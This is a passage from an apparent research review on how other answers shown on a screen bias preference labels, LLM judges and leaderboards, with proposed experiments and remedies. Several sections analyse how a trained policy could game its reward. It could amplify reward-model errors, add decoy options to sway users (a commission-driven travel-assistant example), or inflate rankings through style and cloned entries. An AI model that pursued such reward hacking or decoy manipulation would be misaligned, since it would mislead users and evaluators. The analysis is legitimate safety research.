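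The software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds, and did not replace it. If some models fail more often on difficult prompts, the remaining models are no longer a random selection. Using only screens with all four answers would not solve this, because the prompts on those screens may be easier.

Scores also cluster at 1, 50 and 100. An answer that already scores 100 cannot score higher when the answers shown with it are worse, and a slider left at 50 provides no information. The dataset does not preserve the order of answers on the screen, so nobody can check whether participants reacted mainly to the answer above. Later turns are of little use because each participant's scores determined which model continued.

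PRISM also keeps the target's model fixed but not its answer, because nearly every conversation begins with a different prompt. An analyst could estimate the average effect across thousands of answers, but not the effect on any one of them. As with Mellers and Birnbaum's dot patterns, a lower score may mean the participant used the slider differently, not that the answer seemed worse.

### An experiment with a fixed pair

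A more decisive experiment would keep two answers, A and B, the same and change only what appears with them. Researchers would start with pairs on which earlier labelers split about evenly, because another answer on the screen can most easily change a close choice. They would randomly assign each labeler to one of four versions of the screen and randomize the positions of the answers. Each labeler would rank all the answers shown.

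The last column gives the expected first choices if people's tastes are fixed and everyone notices the flaws in the two poor answers.

| Version | Third answer | First choices (A / B / third) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair alone | None | 50% / 50% / none |
| Decoy | Copy of A with an obvious error | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| Clone | Rewording of A, equally good | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| Unrelated | Answer unlike A or B, as poor as the decoy | 50% / 50% / 0% |

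The main result is the share of labelers who rank A above B. If tastes are fixed, that share should be half in every version, including the one with the clone. A rise only with the decoy would be an attraction effect, and a fall would be a repulsion effect. A rise with both the decoy and the clone would suggest that labelers treat similar answers as corroborating each other, an effect that Eickhoff's experiment could not separate from attraction. If the unrelated answer has the same effect as the decoy, similarity is not the cause.

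If the clone reduces A's first choices to 25% without changing how often A ranks above B, labelers are simply splitting their votes.

A separate group should first check that the decoy clearly loses to A but roughly ties with B, and that the clone ties with A. Rath and colleagues consider the decoy's pattern necessary for the attraction effect. Each labeler should see only one version of each pair, because people who remember their earlier choice may repeat it, as Huber and colleagues suspected in 1982.

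The number of judgments needed in each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who rank A above B in the two versions compared. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 independent judgments per version. Four versions would need about 6,240 in total.

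| A ranked above B, up from 50% | Judgments per version | Score advantage for A | Change in the policy's odds (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 | 0.04 | × 1.5 |
| 55% | 1,560 | 0.20 | × 7 |
| 59% | 480 | 0.36 | × 38 |

An experiment designed to detect 55% would therefore easily detect an effect as large as the 1982 average, but probably not one as small as the wine result.

The requirement of 1,560 judgments per version also assumes that the judgments are independent. If each labeler judges 20 screens and the labeler's judgments have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement nearly doubles, to about 3,040. Comparing each of the other three versions with the pair alone also gives three chances of a false positive. Compensating with a stricter threshold would raise the basic requirement from 1,560 to about 2,080.

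Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Broukhim and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and reading and rating a pair of responses took them 79 seconds on average. At that rate, 6,240 judgments would take about 137 hours and cost about $1,640 in wages. Longer answers and a third response on most screens would cost more, but a university group should still be able to afford the study.

Researchers would choose these companion answers to provoke an effect, as Eickhoff did, so the results would not show how large set effects are in ordinary labeling. To measure that, they could add a version in which the third answer is a random sample from the model that produced A and B. That version would probably need more judgments, because only some of the samples would happen to be decoys or clones.

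## Whether a trained model can exploit the comparison set

Researchers would choose the companion answers in the experiment just described. During training, the policy may generate some or all of the companion answers, and reinforcement learning tends to find whatever raises a policy's score. No experiment appears to have shown a policy learning to exploit a set effect in human labels.

Whether a policy could exploit the comparison set depends mainly on who chooses the answers in it. The policy has no control over the set when a fixed reward model scores answers one by one, some control when every candidate comes from the policy, and full control when it writes several options in one answer. On public leaderboards, developers and organizers decide which models are compared. Only leaderboards provide direct evidence from human votes, so the case for the other settings is mostly inferred from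 how training assigns credit.

### Amplifying errors in a fixed reward model

In the simplest version of RLHF, labeling ends before the policy's training begins, so the policy can't change which answers labelers saw together and gains nothing by writing decoys. But it can gain by producing more of whatever the reward model overrates, including styles that looked good because of the answers shown beside them.

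Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much training magnifies such an error. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their formula applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a fraction p of the starting model's answers have the trait, ideal training with a penalty of strength β changes that fraction by

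p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/m.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over answers with the trait, m₀ is the average over answers without it, and m is the average over all answers.

Suppose a fifth of the starting model's answers use bullet points, and these answers are no better than the others. If they often appeared beside decoys that raised their win rate from 50% to 55%, the reward model would score them 0.20 higher than the others. Training would then raise their share from 20% to 65% with β at 0.1, or to 93% with β at 0.05. Training would not introduce a trait that the starting model never produces, however much the reward model overrated it.

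The exponential also gives heavy weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a trait can therefore spread even if it lowers the average score, as long as a few answers with the trait score extremely well.

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the scores differ only by the bullet-point advantage, the selected answer will have bullet points whenever at least one candidate does. This happens 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16, even if the reward model's error is tiny.

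In the experiments on sycophancy, reward models often favored agreement, and this shifted the policy's behavior in every configuration tested. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with an error caused by the other answers shown, but the formula does not depend on where the error came from.

### When the policy supplies every candidate

A developer who collects new labels partway through training can sample the candidates from the current policy. The policy's outputs then determine which answers labelers see together, which can make a distortion unstable. In the earlier example with four answers per screen, 60% of people liked detailed answers, but only about 17% of the policy's answers were detailed after training.

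If labelers then picked the best of four answers from the new policy, the brief answers would split the votes of people who like brevity. By Xu and colleagues' formula, brief answers would stay ahead only if fewer than 32% of people liked detail. The next reward model would therefore favor detailed answers, and repeated rounds could push the policy back and forth between brief and detailed answers.

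Some newer training methods continuously compare the policy's own answers with one another, without human labelers. Many build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others with it. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament among N answers and gives each a reward of 1 − rank/(N − 1), where the best answer has rank 0.

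*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to train a policy to write long research answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger language model compared them in groups of two or four. Winners earned a point and advanced to the next round. After two passes through the training data, the best policy scored 55.1 on a research benchmark, compared with 50.7 for the best of the other reward methods.

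The best results with groups of two and groups of four were almost identical, so there is no sign that the larger sets harmed training. This is a weak test, though, because scores for groups of four ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 depending on how many times the tournament was repeated. The same model also judged the tournaments and graded the final answers, so a trick that exploited the judge's flaws during training could also have raised the final scores. Yang and colleagues also warn that rising rewards during training do not show that the policy is improving, because its competitors change with it.

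These methods should not reward a deliberate decoy. Suppose ArenaRL compares four answers, one of which is a flawed copy of answer A. The rewards for first to last place are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the flawed copy lifts A from second place to first, A's reward rises from 2/3 to 1, and the reward of the answer it overtakes falls from 1 to 2/3. The copy finishes last, so it gets 0 even though it helped A. Training adjusts the probability of each answer according to that answer's own reward, so the policy becomes less likely to write the flawed copy.

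Training could indirectly make the copy more likely, because the copy begins with the same words as A and training reinforces A. But the copy's low reward counteracts this effect, and from the flaw onward, training reinforces only A. The same reasoning applies when people rank the answers and a developer trains a reward model on the resulting pairs. The copy loses its comparison with A and gets a low score, while A's score may stay inflated. Nobody appears to have tested this argument by training a policy with a judge known to respond to decoys.

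### When answers share credit

The argument changes if all the answers in a set share one reward. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced this approach as set reinforcement learning, and *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models. Poly-EPO samples a pool of answers, forms smaller sets from the pool, scores each set and subtracts the average set score from each score. An answer's credit is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. *SPIRAL* (2026) also credits an answer by the average usefulness of its sets.

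To encourage variety, Poly-EPO scores a set of answers by multiplying its average reward by the diversity of its reasoning strategies. Orney and colleagues note that an unsuccessful answer can therefore receive positive credit if it uses a new strategy.

The same rule could reward a decoy if the set's score came from a comparison. Suppose a screen shows two of the policy's answers and one from a rival model, and the policy earns a point if either of its answers comes first. If its two answers are good and similar, one of them comes first 50% of the time. If they are a good answer and a flawed copy, the good answer comes first 59% of the time and the copy never does. That gain of 9 percentage points is about the size of the 1982 average. The policy samples two good answers and one flawed copy, which form three possible pairs.

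| Answer | Average win rate of the answer itself | Credit if each answer earns its own reward | Credit if the pair shares the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer 1 | 42% | +14 points | −1.5 points |
| Good answer 2 | 42% | +14 points | −1.5 points |
| Flawed copy | 0% | −28 points | +3 points |

With shared credit, training would make the flawed copy more common and the good answers less common. Even without any attraction effect, all three pairs would win 50% of the time, so training would not penalize the flawed copy.

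The policy could exploit this only to a limited extent, because it samples its answers independently and cannot ensure that each flawed answer appears with a good one. If two flawed answers together win 10% of the time, the policy does best when about 16% of its answers are flawed, which gives it a win rate of only 51.4%.

These figures are hypothetical. Poly-EPO itself does not create this incentive, because it rewards each answer separately before averaging. The risk would come from combining shared credit with judgments that depend on the other answers shown.

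### What sways language-model judges

When a language model compares the candidates, the policy can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses instead of people's. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues measured how much irrelevant changes in style affect such judges. Four open models judged pairs of answers to general questions. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more agreeable, under instructions not to change its facts, and the four models judged the pairs again.

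The rewriting reversed about 35% of judgments when the judges compared two answers, but only about 9% when they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The three styles had nearly the same effect. Depending on the judge and the style, the share of judgments reversed ranged from 26% to 43% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for separate scores.

Some rewrites may have improved the answer, and there was no neutral rewrite for comparison. A second test avoided much of this problem by using prompts with formatting rules that software could check. The researchers told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed the rules, judges scoring them separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing them directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%.

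The researchers also made rule-breaking answers sound more assertive. When these answers broke only one or two rules, the judges became much worse at picking the compliant answer in direct comparisons. They stayed accurate when they scored each answer separately, so separate scoring did not simply make them insensitive to differences. This advantage of separate scoring may not hold for every task, since some models ranked translations more accurately when they saw two together.

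Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether style could lift a model's ranking. They had another model make the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six models, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, more assertive. All three rose considerably in rankings based on direct comparisons, while rankings based on separate scores changed less. This shows that the ranking can be gamed, but no policy learned to do so on its own. It also isn't an effect of the comparison set, because the researchers changed the answer being judged and not the one shown with it.

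An appendix to the paper tests whether the ranking of two answers depends on what else is shown with them. Two judges each ranked answers A and B together with a third answer, then ranked them again with a different third answer. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

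These reversals would be hard for a policy to exploit without knowing which third answers help which targets, and the test did not examine this. It also did not measure how often the ranking of A and B would flip if the judge saw the same three answers again, so some reversals could be ordinary inconsistency.

Results were similar for the commercial decision model Jev on bank customers' requests. Rajput and colleagues found that adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it in 15%, though this may include cases where the paraphrase itself became the top choice. When Jev was less certain between the original two labels, the rates rose to 14% to 16% for the first three types of label and 31% for the paraphrase.

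None of these results can be assumed to hold for people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium products after reading a description of the shopping situation. When the description suggested a treat rather than a routine purchase, the models' average rate of choosing the premium product more than doubled. People's choices shift in the same direction. But the models also became less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models reach human-like choices by a different mechanism. The study varied the situation rather than the other products on offer, but a policy trained against a language-model judge could similarly learn tricks that do not work on people.

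### Several options in one answer

When a chatbot offers three drafts of an email or recommends three hotels in a single answer, the policy writes the whole presentation set and receives one reward for it. The policy can therefore be rewarded for including a decoy, and it can tailor the decoy to the option the decoy is meant to help. In the example with the rival model, a policy that wrote both of its options together could always pair a good one with a flawed copy. It would then win 59% of the time instead of about 51%.

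Suppose a travel assistant earns $10 when a user books hotel A and $5 for any other hotel. If users split evenly between A and B, it earns an average of $7.50 per booking. Adding an equally attractive third hotel, so that each gets a third of the bookings, lowers the average to $6.67. Adding a decoy instead, such as a worse version of A, might change the shares to 59% for A, 39% for B and 2% for the decoy, which raises the average to $7.95. A policy trained to maximize commissions could learn to list the decoy without any instruction about decoys.

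This is also a calculation, not an experimental finding. In experiments with people, decoys worked best when the options were described in numbers and rarely worked when they were described in words. The risk is therefore probably greater when the options are hotels or phone contracts than when they are drafts of an email.

Recommendation systems already choose several items at once, as a set called a *slate*. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) describes one method, SlateQ, which assumes that a user consumes at most one item and that only this item earns a reward. SlateQ multiplies each item's long-term value by the probability that the user will choose it, and adds the results. An item that nobody wants could raise the total by making users more likely to choose a more valuable one.

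A system that picks the slate with the highest predicted reward may or may not find decoys, depending on how it predicts choices. Under a logit model, which satisfies regularity, adding a decoy cannot make another option more likely to be chosen. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) presents a neural network that learns how the other options in a set change people's choices, and lists recommendation and human-AI alignment as applications. A more accurate model of this kind could help a developer avoid decoys, but a system that picks slates by predicted reward could use it to find them.

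No experiment appears to have tested whether a trained system learns to show people decoys. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) evaluates slates with simulated choices, as is conventional in the field. If the simulated users have fixed tastes, a decoy cannot raise another item's share. A system could therefore pass such an evaluation without using decoys and still learn to use them on real customers.

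### Choosing the entrants on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. A developer can change the Bradley-Terry scores computed from these votes by changing which models take part, even if every user would still vote the same way. In that case, the distortion comes from how the votes are combined, not from the comparison set changing how users vote.

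Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a vision model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. But a developer who enters several copies and publishes only the best score benefits from this random variation. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

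The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They argue that Arena let a few companies test many versions and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. People still disagree about how serious the problem is.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that entering clones of a model can help its developer even when the Bradley-Terry model describes users' votes exactly. Each clone collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of coming first by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, that developer's chance rises to 53% (10/19).

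A clone also gives every other model a new opponent, but Hays and colleagues proved that this has little effect on any model's chance of winning once each pair has enough votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair. With unlimited votes, clones would all get the same score, so the advantage would disappear.

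Adding copies of other companies' models can also raise a model's rank. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they searched for the model whose copies would raise the target most, added up to ten copies and recalculated the ranking. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, although the average gain was 2.7 places. A useful model to copy is one that loses to the target but beats the target's rivals, much as green lifted red above blue in the color example. When they also added votes on prompts that suited the target, one model rose 45 places.

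The largest gains may be overestimates because each copy repeated the original model's votes, whereas real copies would collect new ones. If the original had beaten a rival by luck, ten copies would make that result count eleven times. Fleisig and colleagues did not try the method on the live site, and they expect Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, to require many more manipulated entries.

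Ordinary decisions about which models to include also affect rankings. In the same data, adding or removing one model family moved other models by up to four places, and for some families the shift was larger than removing an equal number of random votes could explain. Arena's organizers influence this mix too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, without an announcement, which changes the opponents the remaining models face.

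A developer who tests many versions of a policy on a leaderboard and releases the highest-scoring one selects for whatever the leaderboard overrates, much as keeping the best of N answers selects for whatever a flawed reward model overrates. The policy cannot enter copies of itself on the leaderboard.

### Choosing the reference answer

Comparing every model with every other takes many comparisons, so some automated benchmarks compare each model only with a single reference model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reference model matters. They used each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts, with five language models as judges, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs and with Arena's human ranking.

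The table gives results for one judge, DeepSeek-V3. The percentages, converted from the published correlations, are the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order.

| Reference model | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 72% |
| o3 | 91% | 66% |

The worst reference, o3, was also the strongest model. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and on those prompts, comparisons with o3 don't show which of the other models was better. A reference that nearly always loses has the same problem. If a judge ranks all 22 answers consistently, a reference in the middle separates 110 of the 210 pairs formed by the other models, while one at the top or bottom separates none.

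Most of this damage is lost information rather than a set effect, because the judge's opinion of an answer need not change when the reference does. More prompts would help, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that even 750 are too few to reliably distinguish models of similar quality. They found that changing the reference could matter about as much as changing the judge.

If training always rewards a policy for beating the same reference model, the policy may also learn to exploit that model's particular weaknesses without getting better in general. Writing-Zero reduces this risk by choosing the reference at random from the policy's own answers, so the reference keeps changing. But when the reference happens to be the best or worst answer in the group, a win-or-lose comparison gives all the other answers the same result.

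## Interface designs and statistical corrections

The simplest way to stop other answers from influencing a label is to show each answer by itself. But people who judge one item at a time make systematic mistakes of a different kind, and in some experiments, showing a second item for comparison corrected those mistakes.

### Errors in judging one item alone

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale and name the most they would pay for dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers. Nine of those 16 extra pieces were broken, leaving 31 intact pieces in all.

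| What students saw | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee argues that people who see only one item judge it by whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but it's easy to tell that nine broken ones are bad. Students who saw both sets could tell that the larger one contained everything in the smaller one and more. The same reversal occurred with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup and $2.26 for seven ounces heaped in a five-ounce cup, while students who saw both offered more for the larger serving.

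A labeler who reads a single answer about a medicine can easily spot a clumsy sentence but may not notice that the answer leaves out two common side effects. A complete answer with one visible slip could therefore get a lower rating than a short, clean one. This is an inference from Hsee's studies of how people value dishes and ice cream, and the effect should be weaker for experts. Hsee expected people in the ice cream business to know what eight ounces is worth without looking at the cup.

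*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the psychology conference SIPS, describes a repeat of three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. Among people who saw one dinnerware set, the smaller set's advantage was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. Among people who saw both, the larger set's advantage fell from 0.37 in the original to 0.09, on a slightly different measure. The evidence that people misjudge an item seen alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that seeing items side by side corrects the error.

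Side-by-side labels may be the better guide to accuracy and completeness, while single ratings may better predict how satisfied a user will feel, since chatbot users usually see only one answer. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who asks a critic to compare two versions of a book. The critic may correctly identify the better version, even though readers, who will see only one, would have enjoyed the other more.

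Showing items alone or together can also favor strong or weak ones. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which products better than people's natural reference point looked more attractive alone, while products worse than it looked more attractive together. The translation scores partly fit this pattern, because the weakest system gained the most when translators saw several versions on a screen. If Hsee and Leclerc are right, the gap between strong and weak answers would look wider in single ratings than in side-by-side ones, so a developer should not pool the two kinds.

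### Which remedies address which effects

In the table, "removes" means the effect cannot occur under that design, and "untested" means no experiment appears to have measured whether the remedy reduces the effect.

| Remedy | Decoys | Vote splitting | Rating shifts from the same screen | Influence of earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per screen | Removes | Removes | Removes | Remains |
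| Pairs only | Removes | Removes | Order safe in theory, margins not | Untested |
| Random companions and order | Averages out in part | Remains | Averages out | Averages out |
| Fixed reference answers | Untested | Untested | Holds constant if one target is shown | Untested |
| Quality range shown first | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Best-worst choices | Untested | Order safe in simple cases | Order safe in theory | Untested |
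| Hidden repeats | Could reveal, untested | Could reveal, untested | Could reveal, untested | Could reveal, untested |
| Ratings and choices together | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Training or rewording | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Context-dependent model | Untested on answers | Untested on answers | Not designed for ratings | Not included |

### One or two answers on a screen

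Speech researchers have tested how well showing one item per screen protects ratings from the influence of the other items. In the usual test, listeners hear clips of synthetic speech one by one and rate each from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, began with a test of 187 speech systems. They then had new listeners rate only the 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems that had scored highest.

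The worst of the top 11 systems lost 1.28 points, almost a third of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. No clip from these 11 systems had received a 1 in the original test, but many did when listeners heard nothing worse. Chance or a change of listeners may explain some of this drop, the largest of the 11, but each system had about 300 ratings in the original test, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it. Listeners continued to use the higher ratings more often, which suggests they kept some absolute standard.

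The narrower range made it easier to distinguish between the best systems. Among the top 11, only two pairs differed significantly in quality in the original test, compared with 25 in the new one. A developer who wants to distinguish between strong answers could therefore benefit from leaving out weak ones, but the resulting ratings would not be comparable with those from an earlier batch.

Rating items one at a time can also be more accurate than rating two at once. In *Baby Bear* (2024), people estimated how positive product reviews were, and their estimates matched the original Amazon ratings better when the interface showed one review instead of two. Changes in style also affected language-model judges less when they scored items separately, although judging pairs sometimes worked better for translation.

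Showing only two answers at a time keeps the benefit of comparison and removes the third answer needed for a decoy effect or a split vote. It also prevents the reversal that Xu and colleagues found with four answers, though the mix of pairs shown can still distort the results. The main drawback is the extra reading. Ranking four answers gives six pairs from four readings, while showing those six pairs separately requires twelve. With nine answers, ranking requires 9 readings and separate pairs require 72. Pairwise choices also can't reveal the correlated tastes that best-of-three choices can.

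*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared how long people took with six interfaces. The researchers randomly divided 360 people into groups that guided software toward better news summaries or photo colors. People who rated one result at a time spent longer on each result, and went through more rounds, than people who rated several on one screen. Ranking a list took longer than choosing from a pair, but the researchers found no significant difference in time per item.

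### Random companions and random order

If software draws each answer's companions at random, the average label is

average label = answer's own quality + average effect of the companions + random error.

In the range-frequency example, an answer of quality 60 got a rating of 5.1 beside mostly weak answers and 3.6 beside mostly strong ones. If the answer appears on each kind of screen half the time, its average rating is about 4.4. With 100 randomly assigned screens, chance would typically move that average by about 0.08 points. Another answer of the same quality would have the same expected average, so randomization turns the bias into noise, which shrinks as more labels are collected.

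The average of 4.4 still depends on which other answers are shown. If the developer improves the model and 80% of the screens now contain mostly strong answers, the same answer averages 3.9. Randomization controls the mix of contexts, but it doesn't show what people would think of the answer without any context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. This definition of a preference is workable, but it requires someone to decide which contexts to include.

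Most answers in a preference dataset also receive only a few labels, so the labels for any one answer remain noisy. The reward model averages out this noise by learning from many similar answers. This works only if similar answers appear alongside similar alternatives on average. Random sampling from one model does not guarantee this, because a common kind of answer will appear with more near-copies of itself than a rare kind will. Xu and colleagues drew every answer at random, and the reward model still favored the less popular type.

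A developer could limit this problem by removing near-duplicates from each screen, or by deciding in advance how many answers of each style to show. Both methods need a good measure of similarity, and both make the screens less representative of what the model produces.

Showing batches in random order helps keep the answers a labeler saw earlier from systematically biasing the labels, just as grouping answers at random does for answers shown on the same screen. Randomizing the order takes almost no effort when software assembles the batches, although labelers may find it tiring to switch topics constantly. A developer who wants to keep related prompts together could randomize the order of the topics and the order of the prompts within each topic.

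### Fixed references and previews

Instead of varying the companions, a developer can keep them the same. Suppose every screen shows one target between a poor reference answer and an excellent one. The target always ranks second of three, so its frequency value is always one half. The range-frequency formula becomes

J = wR + (1 − w)/2.

The judgment now depends only on the target's position between the two references. With w at 0.5 and references of quality 20 and 90, an answer of quality 60 gets a rating of 4.2 on the seven-point scale, regardless of the other answers in the dataset. If the poor reference has quality 50 instead of 20, the rating falls to about 3.3. Ratings from different screens are therefore comparable only if the screens use equivalent references.

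Audio researchers use a similar method called MUSHRA. Listeners rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100, including the original and a deliberately degraded copy. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier experiment in which scores changed with the proportion of good and bad versions, even though the degraded copies stayed the same. The formula predicts this, because each version's rank depends on the other versions in the set.

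In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) compared speech-compression programs (codecs) using a design that shows only one target on the screen. After they aligned the two scales, scores from this design differed from ordinary MUSHRA scores by at most 3.4 points in one experiment and 0.5 in another. Ordinary MUSHRA is an imperfect standard because its scores also depend on which targets are shown together.

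In the single-target design, a codec called Stablecodec scored below a rival when the degraded copy was very poor, but above it when the copy was better. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the change, partly because Stablecodec also scored lower in a test with no degraded copy on the screen. They recommend references whose quality is just outside the expected range.

*Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), which tested text-to-speech systems, reaches a different conclusion. In Hindi, the fixed comparison sample scored 71, higher than every system in the test, and the paper argues that it made listeners reluctant to give the systems high scores. In Tamil, a comparison sample that scored 20 seemed to have no effect. The paper suggests leaving such samples out, which also saves labor. The comparison between languages is loose, but it suggests that an excellent answer should not be used as a reference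 without checking how it affects the other answers' scores.

References would also take more work for chatbot answers. A codec test can degrade every recording in the same way, but each new prompt needs its own poor and excellent answers. Labelers would also have to read both of these references along with the answer they are labeling.

A cheaper option is to show labelers the full range of quality before they start, so that the first few answers don't set their standards. Hsee's work suggests this would help, because people find an attribute easier to evaluate when they know its range. But it also shows that a range can mislead. Students thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, after reading that the shop's scarves cost $5 to $50 and its coats $50 to $500. If labelers see a different range for each kind of prompt, they may rate a good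 answer to a hard question below a worse answer to an easy one.

The wording of a preview matters too. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a group of listeners who had heard the word "anchors" during training rated muffled recordings much lower when these served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The paper attributes this to the training. Labelers who learn that an example is "the bad one" might likewise mark down any answer that resembles it. The effect of a preview may also wear off, since the influence of the first label in a session at Bing faded after about ten more labels.

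### Best-worst choices and comparisons between groups

In best-worst scaling, a labeler sees several items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explains that these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

In best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items in a set instead of rating each one, which avoids disagreements about what a 3 or a 5 means. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared the two methods by having people judge how positive words and phrases were. They repeatedly split the labels into two random halves and compared the rankings from each. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling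 reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments.

The saving would probably disappear with long answers. Each best-worst judgment covers four items, so 30% as many judgments still requires 1.2 times as many readings. The test also measured consistency rather than accuracy.

Best-worst scores protect against the simplest kind of vote splitting. In the earlier screen with two detailed answers and one brief one, 60% of people like detail. Each detailed answer is best for 30% of people and worst for 20%, a score of +0.10. The brief answer is best for 40% and worst for 60%, a score of −0.20. The detailed answers correctly rank above the brief one, whereas counting only first choices put the brief answer first.

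The method can fail when tastes are more varied. In the earlier example with three colors, red scores 0.4 and blue 0.2, although 60% of people prefer blue to red. A decoy could also affect which item the labeler picks as best, before the labeler marks the decoy as worst.

Other interfaces let people judge whole groups at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one for training simulated robots. The interface arranges videos of a robot's movements by similarity. The user selects two groups and says which is better, and the software turns this into several preferences between individual videos.

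Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. They produced 87% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these contradicted the robot's true score, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Seven of the ten sessions with groups produced a better policy, but the sample was too small for the difference in average performance to be significant.

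Much of the benefit of comparing groups came from the number of preferences. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences in a simulation, groups selected by software produced significantly worse policies than pairs did. Groups selected by a simulated user, who could see the true scores when choosing what to compare, did slightly but not significantly better than pairs.

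Group judgments also create their own set effect. A poor video in a good group can be labeled "preferred" because of the other videos, even if the user would have rejected it alone. Grouping similar videos reduces this risk. Chatbot answers would be harder to group, because two answers can be nearly identical except for one serious error, and people can't take in eight answers at a glance.

### Repeats, double labels and checklists

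Hidden repeats can measure set effects without removing them. The software shows the same two answers again later in the batch, with a different third answer. Labelers sometimes reverse their choices even when the set stays the same, so other repeats should keep the same third answer for comparison. If labelers reverse 20% of their choices on identical repeats and 26% when the third answer changes, the extra six points are evidence of a set effect. By the formula used earlier for the fixed-pair experiment, about 770 independent repeats of each kind would usually be enough to detect that difference.

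Repeats go against the usual practice. Wu points out that RLHF pipelines implicitly assume preferences don't depend on context, so that one annotation per pair is enough. If a tenth of screens were repeats, labeling would cost about 11% more. The two screens also need to be far apart, because labelers may recognize an answer and repeat their earlier choice, which would hide an effect of context.

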